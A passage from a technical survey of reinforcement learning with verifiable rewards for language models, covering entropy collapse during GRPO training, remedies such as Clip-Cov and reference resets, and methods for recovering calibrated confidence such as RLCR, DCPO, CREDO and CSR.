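In mathematics, higher entropy tended to go with higher pass@64, but not with higher single-attempt accuracy. Clip-Cov raised pass@64 the most. It added five points on MATH500 and seven on Minerva, the two largest of the five tests, so the gain does not depend on a few competition problems. Reducing the number of updates per round raised pass@64 almost as much, without any new method.

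The last column shows that higher entropy can come with smaller gains on subjects outside the training data. Training on mathematics with plain GRPO raised coding accuracy from 3.6% to 12.4%, but every run in the table that ended with entropy above 0.1 nats gained less than half as much. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, the five methods that kept entropy near or above 0.2 nats scored one to two points higher than plain GRPO. Because the side effects differ between subjects, developers who train a model on one subject and use it on another should measure them before choosing a method.

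Yu and colleagues compared six methods at two model sizes and found a similarly loose link between entropy and accuracy. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on the 3B model but ended with some of the lowest entropy. KL-Cov had the highest average on the 7B model, at 35.7%. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of the run but still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7B model, compared with 77.2% for DAPO. EP-GRPO's pass@64 on MATH500 was 94.8%, compared with 92.6% for DAPO.

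Measurements by Yu and colleagues also suggest why keeping entropy up may not help. Token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones for all 12 models they compared. On questions where each model had at least eight failed and eight successful responses, the difference was clear in 10 of the 12. A method can therefore raise average entropy by preserving uncertainty in responses that fail anyway. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by mathematical approach. Every trained model they could score showed less variety than the model before RLVR, so none of the methods fully prevented that loss.

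Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues also tried Llama models at first, but these stopped writing out their reasoning within a few training iterations. The settings in this section are therefore starting values, especially for other model families.

### Long runs and the reference model

A penalty for drifting from a reference model limits the loss of entropy indirectly, since the policy can't become much more certain than the reference without paying for it. A common version, which *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* tested, adds this to the loss for each sampled token:

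$$\beta\,(r - \ln r - 1), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.10, the penalty is $0.31\beta$ when the policy gives it 0.05 and $6.7\beta$ when the policy gives it 0.01. Unlike the clipping limits, which reset each round, the penalty measures the total distance from the reference, so it can resist a slow decline over thousands of steps.

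A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop the policy from learning. In the second stage of a Skywork run, a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ pulled the policy back until it was almost the same as the original model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. The Skywork recipe therefore leaves the penalty out.

ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training that Park and colleagues cite, keeps the penalty and combines it with Clip-Higher. To keep training from stalling, it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty then drops to zero, and the policy can move away from the new reference.

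However, each reset builds the entropy the policy has already lost into the new reference. If a policy lost 20% of its entropy between resets, it would have only a third left after five such periods, even though the penalty never looked large. Token entropy can also rise while answers become less varied. In ProRL-1.5B, it rose while answer entropy fell by half. A developer who uses resets should therefore compare the policy with the original model as well as with the latest reference.

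### Choosing a first change

The simplest change is to make fewer updates per round, which adds no new setting and worked about as well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B as methods designed to keep entropy higher. The drawback is that the same number of rollouts then yields fewer updates, and generating rollouts takes up most of the training time in long-reasoning runs. If training becomes too slow or entropy still collapses, the choice of another method depends on how the run is set up.

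Entropy alone would not have been enough to diagnose the worst failures. In the failed Clip-Cov run, the share of responses without a readable answer was an obvious sign. The share of groups with both right and wrong rollouts shows whether the reward can still correct the model. For agents, Verma also recommends tracking the number of search steps per question, which rose sharply in several failed runs about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma treats a rise to 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, though that threshold comes from a few small runs.

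| Situation | What to try first | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Several updates per round, and entropy falls within a few rounds | One update per round, at the same learning rate | Entropy still approaches zero |
| The run needs several updates per round | Clip-Higher, starting at 0.25 instead of 0.28 | Entropy keeps climbing, or collapses later than before |
| One update per round, and entropy still collapses | Clip-Cov on 0.02% of tokens, in large batches | Responses hit the length limit, or few groups have mixed rewards |
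| The developer wants a set entropy level, with one or two updates per round | Adaptive bonus with a target of 0.2 nats, or reweighting with the same target | Entropy swings widely, text turns to gibberish, or accuracy falls in other subjects |
| A long run with a reference penalty stops improving | Replace the reference with a recent checkpoint | Entropy or answer variety drops further after each reset |

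## Checking whether higher entropy brings the uncertainty signal back

Accuracy and pass@k don't measure whether a run that kept its entropy also kept a usable uncertainty signal. Jin and colleagues came closer to measuring this by changing only the weight on entropy and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to its right and wrong responses.

### Token probabilities at different levels of entropy

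They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus, using coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative coefficient rewards low entropy, so it deepens the collapse. A coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy keep rising late in training. For each model, they calculated every response's average log-probability per token and plotted the distributions for right and wrong responses.

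Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Plain GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. Lowering entropy made both changes larger, while raising it made them smaller, and they were smallest at 0.002. The four runs therefore ranked the same for overconfidence as for entropy collapse.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. At a temperature of 1, the average log-probability of the tokens a model samples is about minus its token entropy, so a model with less entropy must give its own responses higher probabilities. The narrower gap is more informative, but it doesn't show that the probabilities became worse at separating right responses from wrong ones, because AUROC depends on the gap relative to the spread. For example, if right responses average −0.20 and wrong ones −0.30, each normally distributed with a standard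 deviation of 0.10, the AUROC is 0.76. It is still 0.76 if training shrinks both the gap and the standard deviation to 0.02.

The spread does shrink in practice. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001, which cuts the standard deviation by more than half. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) similarly reports that the probabilities of wrong responses varied widely before GRPO and clustered near certainty afterwards. These results are good evidence of overconfidence, but weaker evidence that the ranking of responses got worse.

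Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they used a different method to change its entropy. Training only on wrong responses left a wider gap than ordinary GRPO, and training only on right responses left a narrower one. But the model trained only on wrong responses also learned the least. Its average accuracy in mathematics was 17.1%, compared with 21.4% for ordinary GRPO and 14.6% before training, so it may have kept more of the original gap because it had changed less.

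None of these runs measured agreement among samples, and token probability is a poor substitute for it. On Qwen3-8B, Althoubi found that a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off but error with reasoning on. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) also found that the entropy of a single response is often misleading. In many models, about half of the wrong responses had below-average entropy, and nearly a third of the right ones were above average. Predicting whether a response is right only from whether its entropy is below or above average therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.58.

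### What total entropy mixes together

Higher token entropy may not help because much of it concerns wording, and varied wording can lead to the same answer. DAPO-32B and ProRL-1.5B, for example, gained token entropy while their answer entropy fell. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu and colleagues separate the sources of variety with an exact formula. For one question, let $p$ be the chance of a right response and $h(p)$ the entropy of the outcome, right or wrong. The entropy over complete responses is then

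$$H(\text{response}) = h(p) + p\,H(\text{right responses}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{wrong responses})$$

They further divide the variety among right responses into differences in mathematical approach and differences in how the model writes out the same approach. A fall in total variety can mean that the model makes fewer errors, uses more uniform wording, or has lost useful methods. Average token entropy also depends on response length and formatting.

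The same rule applies to final answers. If a question has only one right answer, all right responses share it, so the middle term disappears:

$$H(\text{answer}) = h(p) + (1-p)\,H(\text{wrong answers})$$

At a given accuracy, then, answer entropy can rise only if the wrong answers become more varied. Suppose a model has eight equally likely responses to a question, all of them wrong. Response entropy is 2.08 nats whether the eight responses end in the same answer or in eight different ones, but answer entropy is zero in the first case and 2.08 nats in the second. Only in the second case do the answers vary enough to indicate that the model is unsure.

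Even variety in the answers helps only if there is more of it on the questions the model gets wrong. Suppose a fully collapsed model gives one fixed answer to each question, and a remedy adds a 20% chance that any response randomly departs from that answer. Agreement falls from 1.0 to about 0.8 both on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. Entropy has recovered, but the AUROC of agreement is still 0.5.

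In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six training methods, the amount of entropy a method kept did not predict its accuracy, which fits this account. The trained models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of the original variety in mathematical approach. Models that kept more tended to have higher pass@64 on MATH500, with rank correlations of 0.81 among six 3B models and 1.00 among five 7B models. These samples are tiny, and the pattern did not hold for accuracy on single attempts. The 7B model trained with DAPO kept slightly less variety than the one trained with GRPO (88.8% versus 89.6%) but was more accurate (77.2% versus 71.8%).

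Using several methods doesn't lower agreement between samples on a question if all the methods reach the right answer. Having several methods could still help on other questions if each one fails differently, but Yu and colleagues did not test agreement as a measure of confidence.

### Training for variety in meaning or answers

Some methods use the meaning of responses as well as their tokens. Before training, SENT, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, samples responses to every training question and calculates each question's semantic entropy from the final answers. It then trains in two stages, starting with the questions that have low semantic entropy. It also applies a KL penalty to tokens at low-entropy positions. The coefficient is 0.5 for most of these tokens and 2 for those with high covariance between log-probability and advantage.

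SENT uses semantic entropy only to order the questions and never rewards variety in the answers. It also treats low semantic entropy as a sign that a question is easy, so it would class a question as easy if the model always gave the same wrong answer. On a 1.5B model, SENT averaged 68.6% on pass@k and 44.0% on single-attempt accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 34.9% for GRPO. GRPO was a weak baseline because it lowered single-attempt accuracy from the original model's 37.8%. The evaluation measured accuracy and pass@k but did not test confidence.

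Variety in meaning can also be uninformative. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) found that responses to questions about research papers in the Qasper dataset differed greatly in meaning but less in reward. A method that reinforces every difference in meaning could therefore add variety without helping separate right answers from wrong ones.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) changed the reward to encourage different final answers. They first compared the answers sampled during GRPO training with the same number drawn from the original model. On questions that training had not yet solved, GRPO produced fewer distinct answers. The checked reward gives no update when every rollout is wrong, so this is direct evidence that a loss of variety carries over from other questions. It is not conclusive evidence of sharpening, because fewer random slips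 would also reduce the number of distinct answers, and the two sets of unsolved questions were not identical.

One of their remedies, UCB-Con, gives an answer a bonus that depends on how often training has already sampled it for that question:

$$\min\big(1,\ 1/\sqrt{N}\big) - b_0$$

$N$ is how many times the answer has appeared. With $b_0 = 0.5$, an answer gets a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. Another remedy, Batch, penalises each answer according to how many other rollouts in the current group share it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight rollouts. A question counts as solved once any training rollout has given the right answer.

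| Method | Distinct answers, solved questions | Distinct answers, unsolved questions | Token entropy of wrong responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 0.096 |
| UCB-Con | 2.27 | 4.86 | 0.103 |
| Batch | 2.28 | 5.39 | 0.153 |

Batch added variety on unsolved questions and almost none on solved ones, a pattern that would make agreement more informative. The increase of 0.58 distinct answers is several times the variation between the two random seeds, but the rise in token entropy could be noise. However, the averages imply that Batch had solved about 70% of the questions and GRPO about 76%, so the unsolved groups differ. The number of distinct answers is also a poor measure of agreement, since eight samples can contain five distinct answers whether the most common one appears four times or twice. Song and colleagues judged the methods by pass@k and did not measure confidence.

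### A reward that makes wrong answers disagree

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* does measure confidence. Its method, CSR, rewards right responses for agreeing with the rest of their group and wrong ones for disagreeing. Let $Q$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be the share of the other rollouts that give the same answer. The reward is

$$Q + \lambda\,\big[Q\,s + (1-Q)(1-s)\big]$$

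with $\lambda$ rising from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose that three of eight rollouts are right, four share a wrong answer and one gives another wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, each right response earns 1.29, each of the four earns 0.57 and the isolated wrong answer earns 1.00. Ordinary RLVR would give all five wrong responses zero.

This reward can also break up agreement when every rollout is wrong. If seven share an answer and one differs, the seven earn 0.14 each and the other earns 1. But if all eight agree, they all earn zero and the model gets no correction, as in GRPO. On a hard question, though, one response may be right while the other seven give seven different wrong answers. The right response then earns 1.0 and each wrong one earns $\lambda$, so training favours the wrong responses once $\lambda$ passes 1.

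The experiments used three instruction-tuned models, trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, and tested on HotpotQA and three other sets of short factual questions. Confidence was estimated from the semantic entropy of 16 samples. The table gives averages over the four test sets for the model before training, after ordinary RLVR and after CSR.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
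|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 → 44.9 → 43.0 | 0.173 → 0.186 → 0.108 | 0.747 → 0.767 → 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2 → 33.8 → 32.9 | 0.259 → 0.258 → 0.111 | 0.788 → 0.782 → 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.9 → 44.3 → 44.3 | 0.201 → 0.206 → 0.130 | 0.743 → 0.748 → 0.805 |

(The arrows in each cell run from the original model to RLVR to CSR.)

This is a better before-and-after test of ordinary RLVR than the Countdown project, because it reports AUROC. RLVR hardly changed the average AUROC of any model, although for Llama it raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.809 on the training subject and lowered it from 0.736 to 0.696 on Natural Questions. The Qwen result is weak evidence, since RLVR barely changed that model's accuracy either.

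CSR raised average AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 over RLVR, while accuracy stayed within two percentage points of RLVR's. The gain held under four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples. A reward can therefore make agreement more informative by changing which answers vary. But the tests used short answers instead of long mathematical reasoning, and they included no run that only kept token entropy high. They also counted a question as right when at least half of its samples were right, which guarantees substantial agreement on every "right" question and inflates AUROC for all the models.

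Comparing runs without considering their accuracy would have been misleading. When the experimenters trained Llama on the agreement term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, but its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.99.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same model with and without each remedy, then compare the AUROC of agreement and the share of unanimous errors at equal accuracy. The runs should separate the kinds of variety that a remedy can add:

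| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | The signal left after an ordinary collapse |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov or an adaptive entropy bonus | Whether higher token entropy is enough |
| GRPO with Batch | Whether discouraging repeated answers helps |
| GRPO with CSR | Whether it helps more to spread out only the wrong answers |
| Evolution strategies | Whether a different way of training avoids the problem |

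Evolution strategies score randomly altered copies of a model, then move its parameters towards the alterations that earned the most reward. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that token entropy stayed largely stable with this method but fell substantially under GRPO. After training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO had lower pass@16 and pass@32 than the original model in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved both on average, though GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more. That difference in accuracy is another reason to match the runs before comparing their confidence.

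The simplest way to match the runs is to save checkpoints throughout training and choose those with the same accuracy on held-out questions. The controls for comparing two checkpoints apply here too, especially the restriction to questions that both runs get wrong. The experimenters should also sample the plain GRPO model at higher temperatures to check whether this restores as much of the signal as retraining does.

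Training each of the five methods with three random seeds would give 15 models. With 500 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be 3.4 points, which a fall in unanimous errors from 10% to 6% would just exceed. Drawing 32 samples per question from all 15 models would take 240,000 responses, fewer than Jin and colleagues generated in one pass through their training questions. Writing down the expected results in advance would also help. Althoubi recorded sixteen numerical predictions this way, and five proved wrong.

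A first test may need no new training. Jin and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from each model on more than 800 mathematics questions. Their plain GRPO and Clip-Cov runs had the same average accuracy, but the Clip-Cov run ended with more than ten times the entropy. If they saved the responses, they could check the entropy of the exact checkpoints they tested, then calculate the AUROC of agreement and count the unanimous errors in both runs.

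## Estimating confidence when samples no longer disagree

A developer with a finished model may be unable to run those experiments. If the model gives one answer to nearly every question, drawing more samples soon stops helping, and the developer needs a signal that doesn't depend on the answers varying. The signals that take the least compute come from a single response. Others need extra samples or a second model, and those that take the most compute require retraining with a different reward. Researchers have tested only some of these signals on models trained by RLVR.

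### Token probabilities from one response

Token entropy takes almost no extra computation when the software that runs the model returns token probabilities. *Don't Blink* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, takes the 20 most likely tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes the entropy from these. It then averages the entropy separately over the whole response and over the final answer.

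In mathematics, the probability a model assigns to its final answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by RLVR and used the average probability of its answer tokens as confidence, which gave an AUROC of only 0.52. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it writes that answer with high probability whether or not it is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* instead multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. On five mathematics tests, this gave Qwen3-8B an average AUROC of 0.796 before GRPO and 0.749 after it, so training weakened the signal but left most of it. But a product of probabilities shrinks with every added token, so part of the signal may be response length. A developer can check whether length alone predicts correctness as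 well.

Token entropy carries a little information even when all the samples agree. On the TruthfulQA questions whose ten responses all fell into one group, Liu measured an AUROC of 0.603 for token entropy, while semantic entropy can't exceed 0.5. Across all of TruthfulQA, token entropy reached only 0.52, and in half of the 24 categories it tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.724, and answering only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Token entropy therefore seems better at catching calculation errors than misconceptions. Liu tested a general instruction-tuned model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

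*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that entropy is less informative when computed at a low temperature, because the distribution is so sharp that most entropy values are close to zero. A service that samples at a temperature of 0.6 can still compute entropy from the probabilities at 1.0.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes only a few tokens and needs no access to probabilities. Three groups have tested this method on Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR training on the same collection of mathematics questions. Two of these tests appear in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics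 tests.

| Study | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.644 | 0.775 |

The studies found different results, even for the direction of the change. They used different prompts, test sets and training settings, any of which could affect the result, so a developer can't assume that a published figure for stated confidence will hold for another prompt.

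Models also tend to state the same few numbers, such as 0.9 and 0.95, for right and wrong answers alike. Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail without retraining. They averaged the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one it wrote. If a model gives "0.9" a probability of 0.6, "0.8" a probability of 0.3 and "0.5" a probability of 0.1, the averaged confidence is 0.83. Another question on which the model writes "0.9" may come out at 0.89, so the two answers no longer have the same confidence.

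For the model trained by GRPO, this raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, and for a model trained on code, it raised the AUROC on code from 0.753 to 0.833. Calibration hardly improved in mathematics, where the ECE fell from 0.199 to 0.192. The averaged number is good for ranking answers, but a threshold such as "accept above 0.9" still needs checking against labelled questions.

### Extra samples and other models

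Raising the temperature can make samples differ again. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0 a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.99 and one alternative with probability 0.01, and that each answer is a single token. At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of the usual answer drops to 0.955, and the chance of seeing the alternative among ten samples rises from 10% to 37%. In practice the gain can be much smaller. In Liu's test, the share of TruthfulQA questions whose responses all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but only to 38% at 1.5. In a long solution, a high temperature also adds slips unrelated to whether the method is sound.

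Rephrasing the question can expose answers that depend on its wording. In the financial tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, rephrasing gave a useful but modest signal, since most errors remained when the wording changed. Those tests don't show what rephrasing adds to repeated samples of the original question, or how RLVR affects the usefulness of rephrasing.

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) measures disagreement partway through a response. The method generates one solution and splits it into steps. After each step, it samples five short completions from that point and computes the entropy of their final answers. A solution counts as steady if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

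On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 68.8% of the time when entropy never rose, 50.8% when it rose once and 28.6% when it rose two or more times. The total fall in entropy from start to finish was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.06). On the 500 problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one and 24.2% with two.

This signal is weaker than it looks. Treating "no rises" and "some rises" as two levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.59 on the 300 problems, and 31% of the steady solutions (those with no rises) were wrong. In three repeat runs with other random seeds, the accuracy gap between steady and unsteady solutions was 5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 22 in the original run. Ordinary agreement among three full samples was also slightly more accurate and used fewer tokens. When each method answered the 74%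 of questions it was most confident about, agreement reached 70.6% accuracy with about 830 tokens per question, while the entropy method reached 68.8% with about 1,500.

Zhao tested two instruction-tuned models and did not compare them before and after RLVR. The method seems likely to have two problems on a collapsed reasoning model. If every completion gives the same wrong answer from the first step onwards, entropy is zero throughout and the method counts the solution as steady. A response with 100 steps would also need 500 completions, many of which couldn't reach an answer within Zhao's limit of 150 tokens.

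A checkpoint from before RLVR usually gives more varied answers, so a developer could count how many of its samples match the trained model's answer. If the trained model always outputs 42 and 12 of 20 samples from the earlier checkpoint are also 42, that gives the answer some support. If none match, the answer may be wrong, or it may come from something the model learned during RLVR. The method would thus wrongly flag correct answers on the questions where training helped most. The evidence for the method is indirect because Liu measured how varied the base model's responses were, but not whether they predicted the trained model's errors. Using another developer's model for the comparison avoids some shared errors but, as the financial tests showed, far from all of them.

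With enough labelled answers, a developer can train a separate model to judge whether the RLVR model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second 7B model to do this. In mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the RLVR model's stated confidence, but on other subjects it was only 0.55 to 0.57. Methods that need less compute did worse even in mathematics. A linear classifier on the RLVR model's internal activations reached 0.65. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a small network trained on token statistics averaged 0.575, well below the 0.749 from simply multiplying the token probabilities.

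### Adding a penalty for misstated confidence

If retraining is possible, the reward can include confidence. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues proposed in July 2025, the model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is a Brier penalty. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 at 0.1, whereas ordinary RLVR gives zero in both cases.

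Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, an average of $0.7 \times 0.99 - 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.45$. Stating 0.5 also averages 0.45, and stating 1.0 averages 0.40. Stating the true probability, 0.7, averages 0.49. For any chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right still earns more.

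This second property doesn't hold for every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.31 when the model honestly reported 30% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0, so the model would do better by giving up on hard questions.

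RLCR can also provide a training signal when every rollout is wrong. If seven wrong rollouts state 0.9 and one states 0.5, their rewards are −0.81 and −0.25, so the update favours lower confidence. Systems that discard all-wrong groups, as *DAPO* does, lose this correction. It is also safer to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all the rollouts in a group give the same answer, their rewards differ only through $q$, and the division creates the bias towards overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found.

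Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. Each cell gives the result for ordinary RLVR, then for RLCR.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
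| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The ordinary model's ECE is close to its error rate in every row, as we would expect if it reported near-certainty about almost everything. RLCR improved both measures with little loss of accuracy, though its calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was still high. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

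### Separating the two rewards

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, published in March 2026, argues that accuracy and calibration conflict when one reward trains both, if the model is overconfident but more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Suppose half of its responses to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and half are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Improving accuracy moves probability to the right responses, which raises the average confidence. Improving calibration means lowering that average, which moves probability to the wrong responses because they have lower confidence. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the gradients for accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product.

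The proof computes the calibration gradient as if the accuracy that confidence should match were fixed. But if the share of correct responses in the example rises from 50% to 60%, average confidence rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. A model can also learn to state lower confidence in the same answer. The conflict is therefore a risk of combined training, and experiments are needed to measure how much it lowers accuracy.

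The paper's remedy, DCPO, rewards reasoning and confidence separately. The reasoning tokens get the usual 0/1 reward. The confidence tokens get a penalty proportional to the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the group's accuracy and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If three of eight rollouts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.69 for a right response and 0.19 for a wrong one. DCPO computes a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to the corresponding tokens.

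The distance is an absolute difference, which can introduce its own bias. A model that couldn't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by always stating a confidence of 0.19, the target for most of its responses, even though its accuracy is 0.375.

The same three studies compared GRPO, RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy and ECE in mathematics.

| Study | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
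|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

The first study's evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is its AIME 2024 result, where GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%. Averaged over all five tests, the gap is only 0.9 points when both models have to state a confidence, though GRPO scored 60.4% when it didn't have to. RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO in the second study and less accurate in the third, so it does not always lower accuracy. DCPO matched or beat GRPO's accuracy each time, so it is the safer choice where accuracy comes first. Neither RLCR nor DCPO was consistently better at ranking answers. RLCR had the higher AUROC in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests (0.824 to 0.782), and DCPO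 did in Fan and colleagues' (0.848 to 0.831).

Both methods have trouble getting a model to state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that before this training, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Training updates each value in proportion to how often the model samples it, so a value the model almost never writes gains little probability. Their method, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on its own responses, with the stated confidences replaced by targets spread evenly over the scale. Starting RLCR from that model raised its AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 in mathematics and cut its ECE on other subjects from 0.31 to 0.18. Preparing the fine-tuning data took 1.8 million responses.

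Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, computes confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. It reserves two tokens, and the confidence is the first token's share of their combined probability. Training can adjust this share directly. When each model answered only the half of the mathematics questions it was most confident about, accuracy was 98.6% with CREDO, 95.8% with DCPO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with GRPO. CREDO needs access to token probabilities at inference.

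Other methods change what the reward measures. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains on a smooth approximation of AUROC and reports accuracy at least as high as GRPO's. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier penalty to the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

CSR, the reward from *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (May 2026), spreads out wrong answers so that samples become informative again, instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. It compares responses within the group that GRPO already samples, so training needs no extra rollouts, but it needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. An exact match is enough for numbers, while for sentences the paper uses a language model as judge. Replacing the judge with a count of shared words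 lowered the Llama model's AUROC by 0.03 and doubled its ECE.

With CSR, semantic entropy had an average AUROC above 0.80 on all three models in the paper, while RLCR's stated confidence scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The comparison favours CSR, which used several samples while RLCR used one. The experimenters also trained RLCR by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and its ECE on HotpotQA was above 0.20, compared with the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reported for a different model and version of the questions. Several CSR samples together used fewer tokens than one RLCR response, but only because the answers were short. In long mathematical reasoning, eight samples would use about eight times as many tokens as one.

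### Choosing a signal

| Token probabilities | Samples per question | Retraining possible | What to try first | Tested after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | No | Stated confidence | Yes, with conflicting results |
| No | 2 to 8 | No | Average of stated confidence and agreement | Yes |
| Yes | 1 | No | Stated confidence averaged over digit probabilities | Yes, in mathematics and code |
| Yes | 2 to 8 | No | The same average, combined with agreement | Each part, but not the combination |
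| No | 1 | Yes | DCPO, or RLCR if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable | Trained with checked answers |
| Yes | 1 | Yes | CREDO | Trained with checked answers |
| Either | 8 or more short answers | Yes | CSR | Trained with checked answers, on factual questions only |

A developer who has several thousand labelled answers and can run a second model can train it to judge answers and use it alongside any of these methods, as long as the questions stay within one subject.

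Whichever confidence signal the developer chooses, they should measure its AUROC separately on the questions where all samples agree. A signal can score well overall by flagging questions where the samples disagree, which can be found without it. The test needs enough questions where all samples agree on a wrong answer. If 6% of questions are like this, 500 labelled questions provide about 30. If no signal does better than chance when all samples agree, the remaining options are checks from outside the model, such as running the code, looking up the fact or asking a person.
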